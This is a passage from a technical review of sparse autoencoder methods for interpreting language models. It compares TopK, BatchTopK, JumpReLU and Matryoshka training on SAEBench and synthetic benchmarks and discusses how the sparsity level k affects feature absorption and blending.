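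Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. It has seen only male professors and female nurses, so it has learned to use gender as well as profession. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and checks how much this improves the classifier on a balanced set of people:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

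If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. Removing the latents for "dentist" should reduce the accuracy of a classifier for dentists without affecting those for architects and attorneys. If the dentist classifier loses 25 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.22. The main results for SCR and TPP come from removing 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

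Unlearning is the most practical of the tests. It selects latents that are often active on text about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far accuracy falls on dangerous biology questions while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%. Both are measured only on questions the model originally answered correctly.

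### Reconstruction

Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK scored best on loss recovered, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most methods performed about equally well, but p-annealing and ReLU still scored lower.

BatchTopK's lead is consistent with the original BatchTopK experiments. The benchmark also excludes the start-of-text token, so the lead can't come from using fewer latents on that token.

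P-annealing improved on the L1 penalty here too, as it had on board games, but both methods that select latents by rank reconstructed better.

Yin and colleagues compare TopK and ReLU autoencoders on Gemma and Pythia. On Gemma, the two autoencoders' L0 values are closest at the smallest width, where ReLU has 85 active latents and TopK has 80. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.469 for ReLU and 0.219 for TopK. The loss recovered was 95.1% for ReLU and 97.7% for TopK, a difference of only 2.6 percentage points even though ReLU raised the loss more than twice as much. On Pythia, at an L0 of 79 and 80, the rise was 0.526 for ReLU and 0.222 for TopK.

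At the largest width the L0 values don't match, but one can compare how many active latents each method needs for a similar result:

| ReLU: L0 | Squared error | Rise in loss | TopK: L0 | Squared error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 1.664 | 0.156 | 40 | 1.750 | 0.141 |
| 474 | 1.120 | 0.078 | 160 | 1.142 | 0.062 |
| 1,272 | 0.743 | 0.031 | 320 | 0.879 | 0.031 |

A ReLU autoencoder needs roughly three to four times as many active latents as a TopK autoencoder to preserve the language model's predictions equally well.

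An experiment on Pythia suggests that most of ReLU's disadvantage comes from the activation function and the shrinkage that goes with it. Yin and colleagues took trained ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents, replaced the ReLU with a learnable curve and continued training at about the same L0. At L0 levels of about 40 and 80, this closed around 80% of the gap in squared error between ReLU and TopK. The curve began as a ReLU and developed a steep jump near zero, much like a JumpReLU. In a control at an L0 of 122, the same extra training with the ReLU left in place reduced the error only from 2.60 to 2.54, while the learned curve reduced it to 1.69. Gao and colleagues had closed only part of the gap by correcting the activations alone, but in this experiment the active latents and the decoder could adapt too.

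The difference between TopK and JumpReLU is much smaller, at least on Gemma. Both raised the loss by 0.250 at an L0 of about 20 and by 0.094 at about 80. At about 40, TopK raised it by 0.141 and JumpReLU by 0.156. But the benchmark computes these losses on Gemma at low numerical precision, so they come in steps of 1/64, or about 0.016. The gap at 40 is a single step, which is too small to rank the two methods.

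TopK reconstructs clearly better on Pythia, though dead latents may explain most of its lead. At an L0 of about 20, the widest JumpReLU autoencoder had 65,536 latents, but only 22% of them (about 14,400) were alive. Its squared error was 2.69 in the units of the table. A TopK autoencoder a quarter as wide had about 16,200 live latents and an error of 2.63. At an L0 of about 40, the same comparison gives an error of 2.15 for JumpReLU with 17,700 live latents and 2.08 for TopK with 16,200. TopK and JumpReLU therefore reconstruct about equally well when they have a similar number of live latents, and training that kept more JumpReLU latents alive might remove most of the difference.

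### Interpretability

A method's rank on reconstruction is a poor predictor of its rank on the other metrics. Gated autoencoders recovered more of the model's loss than p-annealing ones, but p-annealing consistently had less absorption. ReLU came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, yet the widest ReLU autoencoders had the best one-latent probing scores once their L0 exceeded 200, which is more active latents than most researchers use. The probe averages each latent over a whole text, which may help these autoencoders because a latent that is weakly active on many tokens can then still separate the classes.

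Probing scores all fall in a narrow range, so ReLU's lead is only weak evidence that it is better. All the autoencoders beat a classifier that uses the model's raw activations one coordinate at a time, which scores 0.65 on Gemma.

Automated interpretability scores differ even less between the methods. Wider autoencoders tend to score higher, whatever the method. To test whether the score depends on the language model having learned anything, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The autoencoders for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but much higher on probing and SCR. A latent can apparently respond to a pattern that is easy to describe, such as a particular word, even when the model does nothing useful with it. High scores on this metric are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder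 has found the model's own features.

### Why every sparsity rule rewards absorption

The largest differences in SAEBench are on absorption, and a small example shows why absorption is so common. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for whatever else is specific to the word "short". The activation on "short" is s + t, and the activation on other words that start with S contains s but not t.

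An autoencoder can learn one latent for s and one for t, which are both active at strength 1 on "short". Or it can learn one latent for s and another for the combined direction (s + t)/√2. On "short" the combined latent is then active at √2, or about 1.41, and the latent for s is off. Both codes reconstruct "short" perfectly, but the second has absorbed the first letter into the latent for the word, and it is cheaper:

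| Cost of the code for "short" | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 2 | 1.41 |
| Penalty with p = 0.2 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |

TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees a place among the active latents for another latent that can reduce reconstruction error. Since all the sparsity rules favor absorption, switching from one to another can't remove the incentive.

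In this example the L1 penalty rewards absorption the least, yet ReLU autoencoders scored worst on absorption. SAEBench's absorption metric may partly explain this. Shrinkage lowers the main latent's activation, so the latent contributes less than the true amount along the letter's direction. The metric then counts every other latent with a positive contribution, however small, as absorbing. An L1 autoencoder could therefore appear to have more absorption than it does.

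### Matryoshka training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, attack absorption through the loss, which makes the first latents reconstruct the input without the rest. For an autoencoder with 65,536 latents they use five nested groups:

loss = E(2,048) + E(6,144) + E(14,336) + E(30,720) + E(65,536)

where E(m) is the squared error when the decoder may use only the first m latents. The usual auxiliary loss for dead latents is added on top. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, across the full width, and each group then uses whichever of its own latents are active.

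In the example, the first group has only 2,048 latents, too few for one per word but enough to include general latents such as the one for s. Suppose that only the full set includes the latent specific to "short". If the latent for s is active on "short", each of the four smaller groups misses only t and has a squared error of 1. If the word latent has absorbed the letter, the smaller groups have no active latents and a squared error of 2 each. The full set reconstructs the word perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss each time "short" occurs, which can easily outweigh the benefit of the place it frees.

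A test on a small model trained on children's stories shows the same thing with real text. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one that activated on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", because a new latent activated on that name instead. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still activated on the name.

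On Gemma, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues compared Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders that used the same data in the same order and the same settings. At an L0 of 40 the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka training lowered explained variance by two percentage points and removed nearly all the absorption. At larger L0, it degraded the language model's predictions no more than other methods did, even though its reconstructions were slightly worse. With five groups, training took about 50% longer.

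In SAEBench, Matryoshka had the best scores on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Its advantage was clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200, and often disappeared above that. As the number of latents grew, absorption got worse for the other methods but hardly changed for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues also saw absorption get worse with width in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, at up to a million latents.

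BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK select latents in the same way, so the selection rule can't explain the difference in absorption. Choosing among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU mostly affects reconstruction at low L0. Whether general concepts keep their own latents seems to depend much more on what each group of latents has to reconstruct than on this choice.

Shi and colleagues point out, though, that the absorption result covers only one kind of concept, first letters, and that Matryoshka does no better than the other methods in the board-game tests, where the true features are known. On artificial data, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso again found better latents along with weaker reconstruction.

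### TopK and BatchTopK under the same nested loss

If the loss matters more than the selection rule, the choice between TopK and BatchTopK may matter less once both use Matryoshka training. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *Mind the Tail*, although on images. They needed an autoencoder to pick training data for image classifiers, so they compared several on activations from DINOv3, a vision model. Each had 16,384 latents and used a Matryoshka loss with ten nested groups.

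| | L0 | Normalised error | Dead latents | Drop in classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 151 | 0.22 | 2,773 | 0.06 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 16 | 0.32 | 529 | 0.09 |
| BatchTopK, k = 16 | 16 | 0.32 | 230 | 0.09 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.26 | 472 | 0.06 |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.26 | 191 | 0.06 |

TopK and BatchTopK had the same reconstruction error and reduced the vision model's classification accuracy by the same amount. BatchTopK had less than half as many dead latents as TopK, but this did not improve its reconstructions. ReLU needed nearly five times as many active latents as the k = 32 autoencoders to preserve the same classification accuracy.

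Image patches may vary less than tokens in how many latents they need, in which case BatchTopK would help less. The table also seems to cover one training run per row, on one layer of one vision model. These results don't contradict BatchTopK's lead on Gemma, but they are a reason not to assume that it would also lead on other kinds of data or with Matryoshka training.

### How far to trust the scores

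The 200-odd autoencoders span two models, three widths, seven methods and six levels of sparsity, which is about one training run per combination. A difference between two methods could therefore be due to chance in training or evaluation.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the first kind of noise by running SAEBench's evaluations five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds. From the spread of the scores, one can calculate how far apart two autoencoders must be before a single evaluation of each can tell them apart with 95% confidence:

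| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

RAVEL is precise, but for TPP the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

Training also adds noise. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. On one-latent sparse probing, SCR with 10 latents and TPP with 20, a different version scored best for each seed. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four versions by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

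A more basic problem with SCR and TPP is that their scores can fall as an autoencoder trains, which, taken literally, would mean that training makes it worse. Chanin followed two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders through 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP scores fell when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell when it removed 500. For both BatchTopK autoencoders, SCR also fell when it removed 10. On artificial data, SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

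This weakens two of Matryoshka's five wins, SCR and TPP. The probing win is also uncertain, because scores on that metric are close together and noisy. The wins on RAVEL and absorption are more convincing. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality, but a drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is hard to attribute to noise.

The audit also affects comparisons among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Metrics tended to rank autoencoders similarly when they differed a lot (an average correlation of 0.44 between rankings), but their rankings of close variants were almost unrelated (0.08). If two selection rules produce similar latents, SAEBench scores probably can't show which is more interpretable. A newer version of sparse probing may help, since it uses 113 datasets instead of five and, for one latent, reliably detects differences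 as small as 0.004, compared with 0.035 in the original.

More datasets would also let metrics that need labelled concepts cover more latents. These metrics examine only the latents related to their concepts, which are a small fraction of each autoencoder. The first-letter test covers 26 concepts, SCR uses two datasets, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning tests for that test to be useful. Only automated interpretability evaluates the other latents.

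The results also depend on the language model. Reconstruction trends on Pythia-160M resembled those on Gemma, but scores that rely on labelled concepts followed different patterns, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents professions or spelling too weakly for the tests to work. That is plausible, but two models are too few to rule out that the advantage itself depends on the model. The choice of layer can matter too, since unlearning scores were close to zero at every width in the last layers they tested in Gemma Scope.

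### The best L0 depends on the task

SAEBench gives clearer lessons for choosing L0 than for choosing among the selection rules. A lower L0 often gave latents that were easier to describe. A higher L0 improved loss recovered and scores on RAVEL and TPP. It also reduced absorption, which makes sense because saving one active latent matters less when many are available. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

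RAVEL and TPP scores were best above an L0 of 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. The researchers suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into one latent, so editing one concept through that latent also affects the others. Chanin's findings are a reason to discount the TPP scores, but RAVEL is precise enough to take seriously.

Many scores change with L0, so a comparison at a single value can favour the wrong method. ReLU, for example, leads on one-latent probing only when L0 is above 200. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new method to train several autoencoders with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. A consistent advantage across that range is also less likely to be noise.

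### Training for longer

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 latents after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million training tokens. Many of the metrics had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards. The researchers warn that a small gain in a score can reflect a large change in quality, especially for wide autoencoders.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on three language models. With 25 to 50 million tokens of activations, loss recovered was generally very close to its value at 500 million. Absorption, automated interpretability and unlearning had no consistent trend, and autoencoders trained on less data often scored better. One ReLU autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 1,300 shows how differently the metrics can behave:

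| Training tokens | Loss recovered | One-latent probing | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.993 | 0.756 | 0.703 |
| 25 million | 0.995 | 0.787 | 0.704 |
| 50 million | 0.995 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| 500 million | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.712 |

Loss recovered had levelled off by 25 million tokens, while probing results were still improving at 500 million. The automated interpretability scores are all close to 0.71, the score a judge would get by never picking a snippet, so the descriptions seem to be of little use at this L0.

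Changing the training data can also improve interpretability while making reconstruction worse. Ghosh and colleagues picked each training activation to be as far as possible from those already picked, instead of sampling at random. This favours long activation vectors. With 5 million tokens on Gemma, the average length was 29% above normal. Automated interpretability was higher than with random sampling in 79% of matched comparisons, but loss recovered was lower. So when two published autoencoders with different sparsity rules differ in interpretability scores, their training data may be part of the reason.

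## Tests with known features and the effect of choosing the wrong k

A language model's true features are unknown, so most SAEBench metrics can only test latents indirectly. With artificial data, researchers choose the feature directions, decide which features are active on each input and add up the directions of the active ones. They can then check every latent against the true features. Generating new data also takes almost no compute, which makes it practical to repeat each training run with several random seeds.

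Artificial data contains only the complications that researchers thought to include, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a language model. A method that fails even on artificial data is unlikely to do better on a language model.

### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

Many earlier artificial tests had fewer than ten features, all independent of each other. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their program creates each activation vector in four steps:

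1. It draws the set of active features. A few features are very common and most are rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%. Built-in correlations make some features appear together more or less often than chance.
2. It applies a hierarchy, which covers 10,880 of the features. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time.
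3. It gives every active feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5. A child's strength also scales with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector.

On average 34 features are active, which is the true L0 of the data. The feature directions overlap slightly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce roughly this much overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

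The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features to find. Each one trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds for each L0. They did not include TopK or p-annealing.

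### Scoring latents against the true features

The first score measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as large as possible, and then averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs:

MCC = average of |dᵢ · true direction paired with latent i|

MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. A latent that points exactly along a feature scores 1, and one that mixes two perpendicular features equally scores 0.71. Even a random direction scores above zero, because with 16,384 features to choose from, it has a similarity of about 0.15 with one of them.

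The second score, F1, uses activations to measure how well each latent detects the feature whose direction is most similar to its own. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 combines the two, as in the board-game tests, and the benchmark averages it over all latents.

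### BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the gap to supervised probes

BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at L0 of 20 and 25, and were very close on MCC and reconstruction. The two methods differ mainly in whether latents share a threshold, so giving each latent its own threshold seems to bring little benefit on this data at low L0.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and F1 despite their weaker reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a linear probe with the correct labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain information that a linear probe can read but the autoencoders don't fully extract.

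The comparison somewhat favors the probes. Each probe used a cutoff tuned to maximize its F1, whereas a latent counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. The probes also covered only the most common features. The gap does not seem inherent in training without labels, since the changes that Claude later found for this benchmark raised F1 to 0.97.

Recall rose and precision fell at higher L0, as one would expect from lowering a detector's threshold. With a lower threshold, a latent would detect more weak occurrences of its feature but would also activate more often on overlapping features. No L0 gave an F1 close to 1, so the choice of L0 can balance the two kinds of error but cannot eliminate them.

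The autoencoders fall short on SynthSAEBench even though every feature in it is a direction, so the common explanation for poor results on language models, that some features are not directions, doesn't apply here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training. Part of the problem is width, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features separately, and latents that cover several features at once reduce squared error. They consider the test fair because autoencoders for language models also have too few latents.

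Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same general pattern when they changed the strength of the correlations, the depth of the hierarchy or the frequency of the features. Surprisingly, the standard L1 autoencoders had the best MCC when feature strengths varied widely, a result the researchers could not explain.

### Better reconstruction with worse features

Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose their latents one at a time. They take the latent whose direction best matches the input, subtract its contribution, and repeat this on what remains until they have chosen k latents. This fixes the earlier example in which TopK wrongly kept latent 2 instead of latent 3. Once latent 1's contribution is subtracted, latent 2 no longer matches anything that remains, so the autoencoder chooses latent 3 next.

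On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit autoencoders explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. More overlap lowered the explained variance of the other autoencoders but raised it for Matching Pursuit, while Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

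The likely reason is that a search through the residual can use any latent whose direction reduces the error, whether or not its feature is present. More overlap gives the search more such latents to choose from. Bricken and colleagues had preferred a simple encoder partly because a stronger one might find features that the model itself cannot use. The Matching Pursuit result doesn't test that claim directly, but it shows that a stronger selection method can lower the error in a way unrelated to the true features.

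*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found an even larger gap between reconstruction quality and feature recovery, on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. When feature frequencies varied, all the methods found only the most common features, though TopK again did best.

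This data is much harder than SynthSAEBench. In 100 dimensions, a random feature's closest neighbour among 3,200 has a cosine similarity of about 0.36, more than twice the SynthSAEBench figure. The results suggest that explained variance is not a reliable measure of feature recovery, and that BatchTopK's better reconstruction on language models may not mean its latents are better than TopK's. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes more generally, from theory and its own artificial data, that autoencoders usually can't recover all the features unless they are extremely sparse.

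### Why too small a k blends features

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off in which fewer active latents give a simpler code but a larger error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 also affects which directions the latents learn, and that the latents learn the wrong directions when L0 is set below its true value.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and the rest contain neither. The true L0 is 1.2, but the autoencoder may use only one latent per input. Compare a correct pair of latents, one for each feature, with a pair in which latent 1 mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4:

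| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct latents | Squared error, latent 1 blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.400 | 0.154 |

When both features are present, the correct latents leave out one feature entirely. The blended latent is slightly wrong on every input that contains feature 1, but its average error is less than half as large. This example keeps latent 2 fixed. If latent 2 can also change, the error falls to zero with one latent for feature 1 and one for the equal mixture of both features. No latent then represents feature 2 alone.

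The same pressure exists with more features and a larger k. Suppose features i and j both have strength 1, and on some inputs TopK keeps latent i but leaves out latent j. If we tilt latent i's direction toward feature j by a small amount ε, then

error on inputs where latent j is left out = (1 − ε)² / (1 + ε²)

error on inputs with feature i but not j = ε² / (1 + ε²)

At ε = 0.1, the first error falls from 1 to 0.80 and the second rises from 0 to only 0.01. The decrease is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. The correct solution is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent moves away from it.

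Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this in experiments with five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number active per input) was 2. They started a BatchTopK autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows fractions because only the total for the batch has to be a whole number. When feature 0 tended to appear with the other four, the latents for the other four each picked up some of feature 0's direction. They picked up a negative amount of it when feature 0 tended to be absent if the others were present.

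Negative mixing is a particular problem for language, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a little "not Harry Potter". They suspect this is one reason steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations, often works badly. The negative of a feature may not correspond to anything the model represents.

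Uncorrelated features did not mix in these experiments, although the proof implies that they should. The proof leaves out the biases, which probably explains the difference. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so including that feature in a latent helps only if the feature occurs more often or less often than usual when the latent is active.

In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained autoencoder with one they built from the correct directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, even though every trained latent was a mixture of features. On a plot of reconstruction error against L0, the standard way to compare methods, the wrong autoencoder would look much better. At an L0 of 1, the trained autoencoder still had the lower error, although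 its latents had almost no relation to the features, according to the post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*.

This also affects how to read the comparisons on language models. A method with lower error than another at an L0 of 20 may have found better directions, or it may be mixing features more effectively.

### What happens when k is too large

When k is above the true L0, the autoencoder can reconstruct the data in several ways, and nothing in the loss favours the correct one. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on a related experiment, used 20 features with a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly off, and at 8, most no longer matched a feature. Latents for rare features degraded first when k was too large, and latents for common features degraded first when it was too small.

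In the experiment with 50 features, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but none were at an L0 of 5. *Position* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders with 40 latents on 40 features, of which 8 were active at a time. Feature recovery was best at k = 8 and fell faster below that value than above it.

Too large a k isn't always the milder mistake, though. Bal counted how many of 22 well-represented features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90:

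| k | Share of features recovered | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0106 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.0017 |
| 9 | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
| 13 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

The error fell by a factor of more than 30 while nearly all the features disappeared. This data has 8 dimensions, so at k = 9 and above an autoencoder has more active latents than it needs to reproduce any input. The autoencoder also has 128 latents for 32 features, and the spare latents probably provide more ways to reconstruct the data without the true directions.

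Whether training approaches the correct L0 from above or below also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders that started at an L0 of either 20 or 2 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11, where they stayed for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. Those that started at 20 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones, apparently because the blended latents form a local minimum that is hard to leave. This result supports k-annealing better than the evidence from training recipes does because it isolates the effect of the schedule, but it comes from a very small data set.

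Another remedy is to train at two values of k at once. In the post on L0, an autoencoder trained on the data with a true L0 of 5 recovered every feature when the loss was the error with k = 4 plus 20 times the error with k = 8. With equal weights, it still mixed some of the features. Multi-TopK uses a loss of the same form but gives the larger k much less weight. Gao and colleagues did not test whether Multi-TopK brings the latents closer to true features.

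### A diagnostic for a suitable L0

On a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at how much the decoder directions resemble each other:

c_dec = average of |cosine similarity of dᵢ and dⱼ| over all pairs of latents

If many latents have absorbed part of the same common feature, they all point slightly in its direction, which raises their cosine similarity. For example, if the feature has a weight of 0.3 in each of two unit-length latents that are otherwise perpendicular, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017.

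On the data with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three seeds for each L0. They compared c_dec with the performance of classifiers that used only a few latents, on over 100 tasks. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the artificial data. On Gemma, it was high at low L0, then fell sharply and stayed nearly flat over a wide range. On both models, classification was best near an L0 of 200, just above the level below which c_dec rises steeply.

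On layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the published autoencoders they looked up have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse. Their estimate of the correct L0 is also above the 50 to 150 that SAEBench recommends as a compromise.

The classification results matter because c_dec alone could be low for reasons unrelated to correct features. But agreement between the two measures on four layers of two small models, including layer 20 of Gemma from a further test, is limited evidence. A task may also become easier at an L0 of 200 because the relevant latents are active more often, even if their directions have not improved.

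Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presented the diagnostic in their August 2025 abstract as a method to determine the correct L0, but in the 2026 version they describe it as a proxy that can help guide the search. They now trust it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled tasks to test the latents on.

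They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training, changing it every 100 steps and checking whether c_dec fell. This worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The effect of changing L0 appears only after many steps, so the search easily sets L0 too low, and an autoencoder that has been trained with too low an L0 may not recover.

### How k affects interpretability on GPT-2 small

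Gao and colleagues had already found in 2024 that no single k is best on every measure. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small with different widths and values of k, and found three trends:

| Measure | As k increases |
|---|---|
| How well short token patterns explain a latent | Generally gets worse |
| How well the best single latent predicts a known feature | Improves, then gets worse |
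| How few output scores change when a latent is removed | Improves, then gets worse at k = 512 |

The explanations came from Neuron to Graph, and the known features came from the 61 classification tasks. The classifiers used each latent's pre-activation, before TopK selection, so the improvement at larger k must reflect changes in the encoder rows, not just latents being selected more often. This supports the view that k affects what an autoencoder learns.

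For the third measure, Gao and colleagues removed one latent at a time and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, at that position and later ones, over 16 positions in all. They summarised these changes with

effective number of changes = (sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

If four scores change equally and the rest stay the same, this gives 4² / 4 = 4. Dividing by the total number of scores gives the effective share of scores that changed. By this measure, removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for removing one coordinate of the activation vector. The share fell as k rose, so latents from less sparse autoencoders had more specific effects.

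This trend reversed at k = 512, where many latents are active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues also found the latents noticeably harder to interpret at this k. Token-pattern explanations scored misleadingly well in an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and k = 512, because a latent that is active almost everywhere is easy to predict.

The first trend is compatible with *Sparse but Wrong*'s finding that a small k blends features. Neuron to Graph tests only when a latent is active and ignores its direction, where the blending occurs. A small k leaves a latent active only on its strongest matches, which are likely to contain its main feature, so the latent can be easy to explain even if its direction blends features. SynthSAEBench shows a similar effect, with precision highest at low L0.

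The other two trends fit the blending account better. Removing a latent that contains parts of several features should affect many outputs, and a blended encoder row should predict any one feature less well. A small k may therefore be fine for describing the texts that activate a latent, but riskier for using the latent's direction to change the model. Gao and colleagues did not test for blending, so it is only one possible explanation.

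### Choosing k by hand or through a penalty

With TopK and BatchTopK, the researcher has to choose k, and training will use however many active latents k allows. If k is too small, the reconstruction loss favors blending features, and if it is too large, the loss no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. Direct control over L0 makes these methods convenient for comparisons, but it also makes it easy to fix L0 at a poor value. According to the authors' post on the trade-off, the only reliable approach for now is to train autoencoders at a range of values. This is simpler with TopK than with a sparsity penalty, but each value still requires a full training run.

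With a penalty, L0 depends more on the data than it does with a fixed k. A latent stays active if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so the number of active latents can settle near the true number of active features. This happened with the newer JumpReLU recipe, where L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. This advantage is lost if a controller forces L0 to a target, because someone has to choose the target.

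Other penalties may not work as well. In Bal's experiments, the L0 of L1 autoencoders changed steadily with the coefficient instead of settling at a particular value. At an L0 of about 4, the L1 autoencoders recovered 77% of the well-represented features, compared with 100% for TopK. They also recovered fewer features as L0 rose. No comparable test covers p-annealing. Its penalty approaches a count of active latents, as JumpReLU's does, so its L0 might settle similarly. But its final L0 also depends on how the coefficient changes during training.

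Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU does better than BatchTopK at high L0 on Gemma because its latents have separate thresholds. The encoder biases in their BatchTopK autoencoders varied much more between latents than those in the JumpReLU ones, as one would expect if the biases partly made up for the lack of separate thresholds. The two kinds of autoencoder also had different training losses, so the thresholds may not be the only cause.

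### Whether a language model has one true L0

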